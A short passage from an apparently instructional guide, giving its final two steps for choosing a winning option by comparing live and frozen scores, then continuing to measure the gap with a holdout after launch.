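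5. **Choose the narrowest response that works.** The operator forbids automatic starts and tests the winner again. It scores 10.9 live and 10.6 frozen, so its excess gap is 0.2, within the usual range. Its live lead over the baseline falls from 1.3 minutes to 0.8. Ranking by frozen score would also have ignored the benefit of the reminders.
6. **Keep measuring after launch.** The operator keeps the original snapshot and a holdout, and repeats the comparison after six months. If the excess gap has grown beyond 0.3 by then, the operator returns to step 4.
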